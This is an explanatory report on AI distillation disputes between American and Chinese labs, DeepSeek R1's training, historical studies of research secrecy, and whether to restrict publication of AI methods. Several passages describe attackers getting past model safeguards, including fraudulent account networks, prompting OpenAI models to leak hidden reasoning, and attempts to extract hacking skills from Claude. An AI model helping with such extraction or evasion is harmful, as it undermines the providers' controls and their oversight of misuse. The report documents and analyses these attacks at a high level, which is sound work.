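Answers that include the working are more useful for training another model than final answers alone, because the steps in a full solution also apply to other problems. Reasoning models write out this working, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer, but the leading American companies now hide most of it from customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries.

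A distiller can also use the teacher as an examiner that grades the student's own attempts, or have it write new problems.

The quality of training examples can matter more than their number. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at American universities, collected 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and trained one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The 1,000 examples would not have helped so much if the Qwen model had not already learned a lot of mathematics. Cohen and Levinthal's point about absorptive capacity seems to apply to models as well as to firms.

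DeepSeek compared distillation with the main alternative, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. It trained one copy of a Qwen model by reinforcement learning and another on answers from R1. The first solved 47 percent of AIME problems. The second solved 72.6 percent and took much less computing to train. But DeepSeek had to build R1 first, and it concluded that surpassing the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

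### The accusations

American companies had complained of distillation since early 2025, and in February 2026 they gave details. In a memo to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, TechInformed reported. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

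Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and using software tools, and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

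Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories got access through resellers, who ran large networks of accounts under false identities and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Anthropic said it identified the customers behind the accounts from internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

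When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By comparison, Carl Zeiss Jena waited well over a year for the Stasi to deliver material on a memory chip. Distillers still need time and chips to train their own model, but they can start copying a new one almost as soon as it is released.

In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with its models through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

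The September follow-up, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), reported much higher totals and named seven laboratories, with counts for five of them. Dividing each count by the number of days it covers gives a rough daily rate.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
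| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's 151 million overlaps with the 28.8 million from June, so adding them would count some twice. The other two laboratories were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which Anthropic said had set up a reselling business through a shell company.

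Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some for training. The forwarding also sent Chinese and Russian government material to an American company. A Moonshot customer that Anthropic thought probably had ties to the Chinese army had uploaded footage of one person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, including live passwords.

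The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI.

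Three weeks later OpenAI blamed Moonshot for part of a campaign that had begun in early July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the operators manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it says it stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for tying the core of the activity to Moonshot. OpenAI told him that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

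### Replies from China

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the distillation accusations groundless but also described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies use too. The spokesperson said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

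Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In July, American officials had claimed that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was built on stolen work. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers objected because they saw no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3 itself.

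The three agencies later said Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable had been on sale only since June, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to collect the data. Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently an unsuccessful attempt by Zhipu, and said Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Anthropic's Opus models. The agencies may have had other evidence, but they did not publish any.

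Distillation is an ordinary technique, as the ministry says, but the American complaint is about false identities and broken terms of sale. Those make Anthropic's case stronger than a complaint about someone reading a journal. However, American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

### What the counts do not measure

None of these disclosures shows how much better any Chinese model became. An exchange may be one line or a long programming session, and the distiller may throw it away. Some exchanges were not training data. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba had Claude help with its engineering. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's totals may also include requests they forwarded for customers.

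The scale and sophistication of the campaigns do not establish that distillation was the core of Chinese AI development, although the agencies inferred this from them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion from American models would have been a tiny fraction of its data. That doesn't rule out a large effect, because 1,000 good examples were enough to make a large difference in *s1*. Only the Chinese companies could test this properly, by training the same model with and without the American data.

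Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in these accusations, since they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports, and in February it argued that distillation explains much of the rapid Chinese progress that critics cite as proof that those controls have failed. It may be right, but it did not show how much of the progress came from distillation.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to trace a capability to its source. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude and another American company's model. Anthropic then warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos in hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Zhipu may have got those skills from the less protected models or developed them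 itself, but either way Fable's safeguards did not stop GLM-5.3 from catching up with Mythos.

### Attempts to stop it

American companies have made distillation harder since the summer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences that include closing accounts and training models to resist distillation. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reported in October that its safeguards reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Both companies measured attacks they knew about, and distillers have changed their methods before.

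Defenses against distillation also burden honest customers. EconoTimes reports that some developers had to rewrite software that used Claude, and that Anthropic's filters could block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the model's reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. The three agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company suspects the wrong customer, that customer will get worse answers without knowing why.

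### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are the best case for comparing the channels. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent one, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought well, and that o1 kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. On AIME, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the data and the full chains of thought, partly to keep its competitive advantage.

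DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, with its weights and a paper on the method. The most revealing experiment in the paper is on an earlier version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with the base version of V3, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and gave it problems with answers that a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer i earned a reward rᵢ, mainly for being right. Training then scored the answer against the rest of its group:

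Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

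DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero any worked solutions during this stage, yet its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its answers also grew longer as it began to check and revise its own work. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start and about 800,000 examples later, mainly to make the model's answers more readable and the model more useful for general tasks.

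There is good evidence that much of this was DeepSeek's own work. DeepSeek published the group-scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained in a broadly similar way, on the same day as R1, so more than one Chinese laboratory was evidently able to use the approach.

Both laboratories could also draw on open literature, much of it American. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models answer better when they write out their reasoning. The same year, a group from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own chains of thought, using those that had led to right answers. OpenAI then announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale. As with the Smyth Report, rivals learned which approach was worth funding, even though the details were missing.

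The case for distillation is weaker, at least for the reasoning itself. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek answered indirectly that September, writing in the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature* that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from those indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added any in the last phase of that training. Outsiders cannot check this because the data are not public. But GPT-4o solved only 12 percent of the AIME problems, so a model that solved 71 percent is unlikely to have learned its reasoning from GPT-4o's text.

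The agencies' advisory adds little support to the case. It lists the American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but leaves out o1. Most of the listed models, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1. DeepSeek did update both R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those versions. Even so, several of the listed models came out after mid-2025, when the agencies say this distillation ended. The agencies also list mostly the skills of a general assistant, such as legal work, creative writing and answering questions. DeepSeek may well have used American models to improve these skills without learning mathematical reasoning from those models.

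Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect of its method in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told the journal's news service that he could not rule out that R1 had used OpenAI data, but that replications like this one suggested the method was good enough without it.

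DeepSeek most likely built R1's reasoning from published ideas, its own algorithm and the knowledge that o1 worked. Distillation may have improved the finished model. OpenAI's secrecy about its method did not stop DeepSeek, and nobody knows how much it delayed R1.

### American use of Chinese models

Once DeepSeek had published, American researchers outside the leading laboratories could also study a working training method of the kind OpenAI had withheld. American companies used DeepSeek's R1 model as well. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Nvidia trained several Qwen models on R1's answers and released the resulting models in July, openly describing how it had made them.

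Nvidia's work supports the commerce ministry's claim about American distillation, but DeepSeek's licence expressly allows people to distil R1, so Nvidia did not need false accounts. The agencies also fail to separate permitted distillation from unauthorised distillation. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and adapt.

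Soviet engineers copied IBM's designs and gave IBM nothing comparable in return. Chinese laboratories, by contrast, have put several of their best models online, and Johnson describes them as good enough for many users at little or no cost. Doing so makes sense for the laboratories because foreign customers who may hesitate to send their data to a server in China can run an open-weight model on their own machines. The exchange is still uneven in places, since Chinese companies rarely release their training data and Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed.

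### Beijing's export limits

China may restrict some of what it has been giving away. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies they would ban or restrict from export, 23 of them in AI. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size, although the draft does not name them.

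The commerce ministry cited national security and the need to keep AI under human control. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the move could be a response to similar Western demands. In June, the US Commerce Department had similarly asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the restriction.

The rule would matter most if officials counted posting a model's weights online as exporting it. American researchers would then lose free access to the largest new Chinese models but keep the copies they already had. Smaller models would mostly be unaffected, and a laboratory could easily avoid the size limit by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

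### The gap between American and Chinese models

The usual measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests. SCSP, a Washington policy group that wants stronger protection against distillation, uses it in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* to compare the best American and Chinese models. SCSP estimates that the American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to roughly 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points, 163 to 158.

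The best American score rose by about 21 points in the 17 months between R1 and Fable 5. At that pace, a gain of 5 points takes about four months and a gain of 9 points about seven, though this conversion is rough.

These movements are poor evidence about distillation. Most of the period in which China caught up came before late 2024, the earliest date in the agencies' advisory. The gap then widened during 2025, when several of the campaigns the agencies describe were under way, though it might have widened further without distillation. SCSP acknowledges that the index cannot separate Chinese engineering from copied American capability.

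SCSP's comparison of Fable 5 with K3 leaves out later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap may have changed. The index also compares only the best models, and a laboratory a few months behind on quality may be much further behind in the number of people it can serve. A shortage of chips could be one reason Moonshot was sending its customers' requests to Claude.

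## Measured effects of secrecy and of lost access to foreign research

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without American models to learn from. In older sciences, though, wars and political upheavals have sometimes cut off one group of researchers from foreign work and left a similar group almost untouched. Economists treat these episodes as natural experiments, comparing the two groups to estimate how much researchers lose when foreign work stops arriving. They have used the same approach to estimate what a country loses when it keeps its own inventions secret.

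### German science and the First World War

Before 1914, scientists in Europe and America usually received each other's journals within weeks. World War I split the leading scientific countries into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

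*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how the First World War interrupted scientific exchange, partly from the date stamps Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Delivery of the British journal *Nature* slowed only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. When congresses resumed in 1919, the organisers excluded Germans from all of them.

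In a sample of 35,126 scientific papers, the share of citations that went to recent enemy research soon fell by about 85 percent, relative to citations of research from home. Some authors may have left out enemy names on purpose, but citations to enemy work from before the war did not fall disproportionately, so most authors probably hadn't seen the newer papers.

To estimate the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. For each field in each country, they calculated what share of its prewar citations had gone to leading research from the enemy camp, from friendly foreign countries and from home. Leading research meant papers that eventually ranked in the top 1 percent of their field by citations. In simplified form, their equation is

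Y = β₁(E × Post) + β₂(F × Post) + scientist effects + year effects + controls + error

Y is the number of papers a scientist published in a year, measured in standard deviations for the field. E and F are the prewar shares for enemy and friendly foreign research, and Post is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The share for home research is the baseline, so β₁ measures how much more output fell among scientists who had relied on the enemy's best work than among those who had relied on their own country's. The estimate was −1.73, which means a scientist's output fell by about 0.017 standard deviations more for each percentage point of the field's prewar citations that went to leading enemy work instead of leading home work.

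The First World War reduced American scientists' access to research from enemy countries, mainly Germany. Before the war, this research accounted for 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research, but only 6 percent of biologists'. By one estimate, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if they had kept pace with the biologists.

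Losing access to the very best research did the most damage. When Iaria and colleagues widened the definition of leading research to the top 3 percent, the estimated effect fell by more than half. They also found fewer new scientific words, such as "isotope" or "magnetron", that later appeared in patents, so the loss of access apparently affected technology too.

The chief difficulty is that the war disrupted research in many other ways. Iaria and colleagues checked for several of these, and the result held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. Obituaries showed no unusual death rate among the scientists who had relied on foreign work. Two doubts remain. In the main comparison, the loss among scientists who had relied on enemy research was not statistically distinguishable from the loss among those who had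 relied on research from friendly foreign countries. The first group's relative output also had not recovered by 1930, several years after the journals and invitations returned. Lost training and contacts could explain that, but so could a slower change in those fields unrelated to access.

The split also cut off journals, meetings and personal contact at the same time, so a government that restricted only its journals would probably do less harm to foreign scientists.

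### Translations after communism

Communist governments limited what their citizens could read. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) uses data on 800,000 translations to study what happened when those governments fell. Translations from Western languages into the languages of communist countries rose fourfold and quickly reached the levels usual in the West, while translations between communist languages fell by two-thirds. Translations caught up more in the applied and social sciences than in other fields.

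The speed of the change suggests that readers had wanted Western books all along. But the collapse also changed incomes, trade and the publishing business, so the end of censorship cannot explain all of it. Translations are evidence that books became available, but not that anyone used them to build anything. The figures are especially weak evidence of what Soviet weapons engineers had lacked, because VINITI had supplied them with Russian abstracts of foreign papers for decades.

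### German books in American libraries

To maintain access to German science during the Second World War, the United States government began seizing German-owned copyrights in 1942 and licensing American publishers to print exact copies of the books. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018), a draft of a later published study, followed 334 of these reprints in chemistry and mathematics and found that the average price fell by 25 percent. The price of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400 a set, and its American publisher sold more than 600 sets.

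Biasi and Moser first compared English-language citations to each book with citations in other languages, because the cheap copies mostly benefited authors writing in English. But American science grew so fast after the war that English-language citations might have risen anyway, so they also compared the reprinted books with German-language books from Switzerland, whose copyrights the United States left alone because the Swiss were neutral. Combining the two comparisons, they estimated that the program raised English-language citations to the reprinted books by 67 percent.

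By 1956 the reprints had reached both rich and poor libraries, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Mathematicians gained more than chemists, probably because chemists still need laboratories even when books are cheaper. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity.

Publishers presumably chose to reprint the books they expected to sell. Biasi and Moser tried to correct for this by matching reprints to Swiss books in the same field with similar earlier citations, but found only 39 suitable Swiss books for 214 reprints. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. In the version published in 2021, they again concluded that cheaper access led to more new research, mainly by helping scientists at less affluent institutions.

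The gain came too late to help much in the war. Citations did not clearly rise until about 1947, and library loans of the reprints peaked around 1955. The average book was already five years old in 1944, so the benefit came from solid reference works, whereas American biochemists after 1914 were hurt by losing the newest papers.

### How a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 makes an exception to the rule that patents are public. If the government decides that publishing an application would endanger national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An inventor who discloses it anyway can go to prison for up to two years, as the office warned George Davida in 1978.

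An order lasts one year, but the agency that asked for it can have it renewed as often as it thinks necessary. The Act allows inventors to appeal. Once the government lifts the order, the Patent Office can grant the patent and publish it.

Secrecy orders on new patent applications are now rare. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) reports that the Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications. More orders are in force at any time than are issued in a single year, because old orders can continue for decades. Two wartime applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

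Officials have also thought about using secrecy orders much more widely. A declassified list from 1971 shows that they considered restricting solar generators, computer-aided design and a fast way of making photographic prints. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy to inventions that mattered to the economy. Business groups replied that this would discourage research and keep technical information from other inventors.

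### The wartime orders

Gross tested such objections using the much larger program that preceded the 1951 Act. Between 1940 and 1945 the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. At the peak they covered more than half the applications in cryptography, radar and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted most of the remaining orders at once, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 were left, mostly on nuclear energy.

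Gross first measured the orders' effect on companies that had received at least one. He compared each company's patenting before and after the war according to the share of its wartime applications that had been secret. The estimates imply that a company whose applications in a given technology had all been secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in it between 1946 and 1950 than a company with hardly any secret ones. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. The decline was largest among small companies. Companies with wartime government research contracts showed no clear effect, perhaps because the government was a customer that was allowed to know what they had invented.

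The orders could also keep products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never evaluated for secrecy were in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The search covered only one company, and a rival may have sold something similar in the meantime.

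It is harder to tell whether secrecy held back other inventors, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more citations than ordinary ones, but given that selection, this does not show that secrecy helped. Gross got around the problem by using filing dates, since an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 came out within months. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference changed over the war.

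Secrecy reduced later citations to patents from companies without government research contracts. Relative to ordinary patents, these companies' secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940. The extra citations came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, so inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work but not abandoned the subject. Gross found no such pattern in contractors' patents, and no significant effect across all companies. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may have protected them from this loss.

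Patent citations are an imperfect measure here. The Patent Office began printing them only in 1947, so Gross could not see the earliest follow-on work. A company that patented less may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets. The results also do not establish a large loss for the country as a whole, since the technologies with the most secrecy orders grew quickly after the war.

Gross also tested whether the orders had kept anything secret by tracing new technical words from the titles of secret patents through other patents and millions of scanned books. Use of these words jumped in 1945, when the orders ended, and he concluded that the program had largely kept the inventions out of public view. Foreign governments could still have learned of them through spying, which a count of words in books would not reveal. Soviet spies reported on the atomic bomb project despite its much stricter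 secrecy.

### Orders on patents from 1982 to 2000

A world war is an unusual time to study invention, so evidence from more recent secrecy orders is useful. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) identified 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government had kept secret under such orders and later released. The orders lasted about four years on average, and the longest lasted 23.

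Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so instead of counting its citations, De Rassenfosse and colleagues looked at the older, public patents that the secret invention had built on. Suppose that two antenna patents have attracted equal interest, and an inventor then improves on each. The Patent Office publishes one improvement and keeps the other secret. If inventors learn from published improvements, the antenna patent whose improvement was published should then attract more new work than the other.

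They matched the older patents by technology, filing year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and the number of citations received before the secrecy order. For orders lasting at least three years, this left 505 patents whose improvements had become secret and 1,244 whose improvements had not. The first group received about 1.35 fewer citations during the secrecy period, or 41 percent of the average for the whole sample. With a statistical model better suited to counts, the gap was 29 percent. It did not close in the five years after the orders ended.

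Citations did not fall after secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. In that period the Patent Office did not publish applications until it granted them, which usually took about two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. If officials had simply been choosing inventions in declining fields, citations should have fallen after short orders as well.

The greatest weakness is that nobody can count inventions that never reached the Patent Office. Engineers who knew a subject was sensitive may have kept working but stopped filing, and some follow-on inventions may have received their own secrecy orders. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore separated citations by Pentagon research contractors, who were the most likely to know about the orders, from everyone else's. Citations fell by about 0.6 per patent among contractors and about 0.9 among other inventors,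 although the other inventors had cited these patents less to begin with. Much of the missing work was therefore probably never done, or at least not by people with an obvious reason to hide it.

Gross also found the clearest losses among those who were not government contractors. A government can reduce the losses from secrecy by letting selected companies see the secret work, but it has to guess who would have found a use for it. The companies it already knows are the easiest to include, but this evidence suggests that most of the loss occurs elsewhere.

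### Applying the estimates elsewhere

These percentages measure different things, so subtracting the home side's loss from the rival's would not show whether secrecy is worthwhile. Iaria and colleagues estimated changes in scientists' output, while de Rassenfosse and colleagues counted citations to older patents. Still, it appears that scientists produce less when they lose access to important foreign work, and that a country gets fewer improvements on the inventions it hides. The East German espionage study also suggests that access helps the collector, since industries that received more stolen information caught up faster.

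How much a rival loses depends first on how concentrated the field is. American biochemists suffered in 1914 because so much of the best biochemistry came from Germany. American biologists could turn to colleagues at home and in Britain, so a German embargo on biology journals alone would have achieved little. The National Academies panel likewise asked whether a rival could get the research elsewhere.

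A secret can delay a rival only until he discovers it himself or reads it in another country's journal. In the *Progressive* case, outsiders needed only about six months to find the same thing. The harm at home can last longer, because an American inventor under a secrecy order still cannot publish or freely sell the invention after a foreigner has announced it. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, reported that his contractors feared that, for this reason, foreign companies would beat them to market.

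Rediscovery can also take much longer than expected. Fermi and Anderson's measurement of carbon was ordinary physics that a competent laboratory could repeat, and American physicists could not have known that the Germans would get it wrong. If the Germans had measured correctly, withholding the paper would have gained the Americans very little.

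## Whether to restrict the publication of AI research

When OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory in December 2015, they promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Other leading AI laboratories also published many of their most important methods at the time. The large American laboratories now keep most of their training methods secret, at least partly to protect their business. Whether the government should also restrict publication became an urgent question in the autumn of 2026, when three of these laboratories stopped research on code-breaking at the NSA's request.

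### From open papers to trade secrets

OpenAI's promise started an argument about how open AI research should be. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people disagreed about this both inside and outside the AI safety community. Many of them feared concentrating the power to create a general AI and determine its values, a fear she considered justified.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the opposite worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), that openness about code and science could make the race to build advanced AI closer. He considered openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, and expected the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good. A laboratory that is two years ahead can spend six months making its system safer and still finish first. If it has published everything and its rivals are one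 month behind, it may lose the race by taking any safety measure that delays it more than a month. This applies to two companies in the same city as much as to two countries.

Bostrom also used Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity to explain that companies do open research because it helps them keep up with others' research.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, because it feared people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a paper on the method but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then two computer science graduates had trained and released a copy of about the same size, using roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November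 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The episode is poor evidence about withholding ideas, though people often cite it as proof that withholding doesn't work. OpenAI had published the idea in February and held back the finished product, which outsiders took six months to reproduce.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected to how AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw often favours the defender, because the maker can send every user a fix. There is no comparable fix when a paper shows how to generate persuasive propaganda. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that whether publication favours attackers or defenders depends on whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. Their framework is theoretical, so it identifies what to find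 out about a paper but doesn't settle any particular case.

By 2023 commercial competition had become at least as important a reason to withhold AI research as the risk of misuse. In March OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell how much each had mattered. Google had published the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017, and OpenAI had used it to build a rival product. The Washington Post reported that in early 2023 Google told its researchers to publish only after the company had turned their work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

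The main American laboratories now publish what a new model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what theorems or software flaws it has found, but little about how they trained it. An American ban on publishing frontier training methods would therefore affect the big companies less than it would have in 2017, and would mainly restrict universities and smaller firms. DeepSeek and some other Chinese laboratories publish more of their methods than the main American laboratories do.

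### What the law allows

American export controls exempt published research, so a laboratory that posts a training method on a public website needs no licence. The exemption does not cover methods that a company keeps private, and whether the company may send one abroad depends on the method, the destination and the recipient. A company may therefore need a licence to share an unpublished method with a single foreign engineer, even if it could lawfully publish that method.

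The Commerce Department tried to control model weights in January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. Its rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It left out open-weight models, which anyone could already download, and closed models weaker than the best open one.

The threshold was high for the time. Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter for each token of training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

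6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about a thirtieth of the limit. A laboratory could build a very good model without coming near it.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the control never stopped any exports. The department said the rule was too bureaucratic and would hold back American innovation.

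In June 2026, the government temporarily restricted access to two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls forced Anthropic to pull both back and threatened to disrupt some of the NSA's own work with advanced AI (Defense One, 2026).

None of these measures applies to a published paper, so officials who wanted to stop publication would need some other authority. They can classify information, but only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They can also put conditions in contracts and impose secrecy orders on patent applications. A company that pays for its own research and doesn't apply for a patent may avoid all three. If officials asked a court to stop publication, they would face the same constitutional objections as in the *Progressive* case, probably without a statute as specific as the Atomic Energy Act.

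### The case for keeping methods secret

A rival that wants more computing power has to buy chips and build data centres, but its engineers can read about a training method in an afternoon. DeepSeek's group-scoring formula fits on one line, and a Berkeley group reproduced the basic effect of R1's training for about $30.

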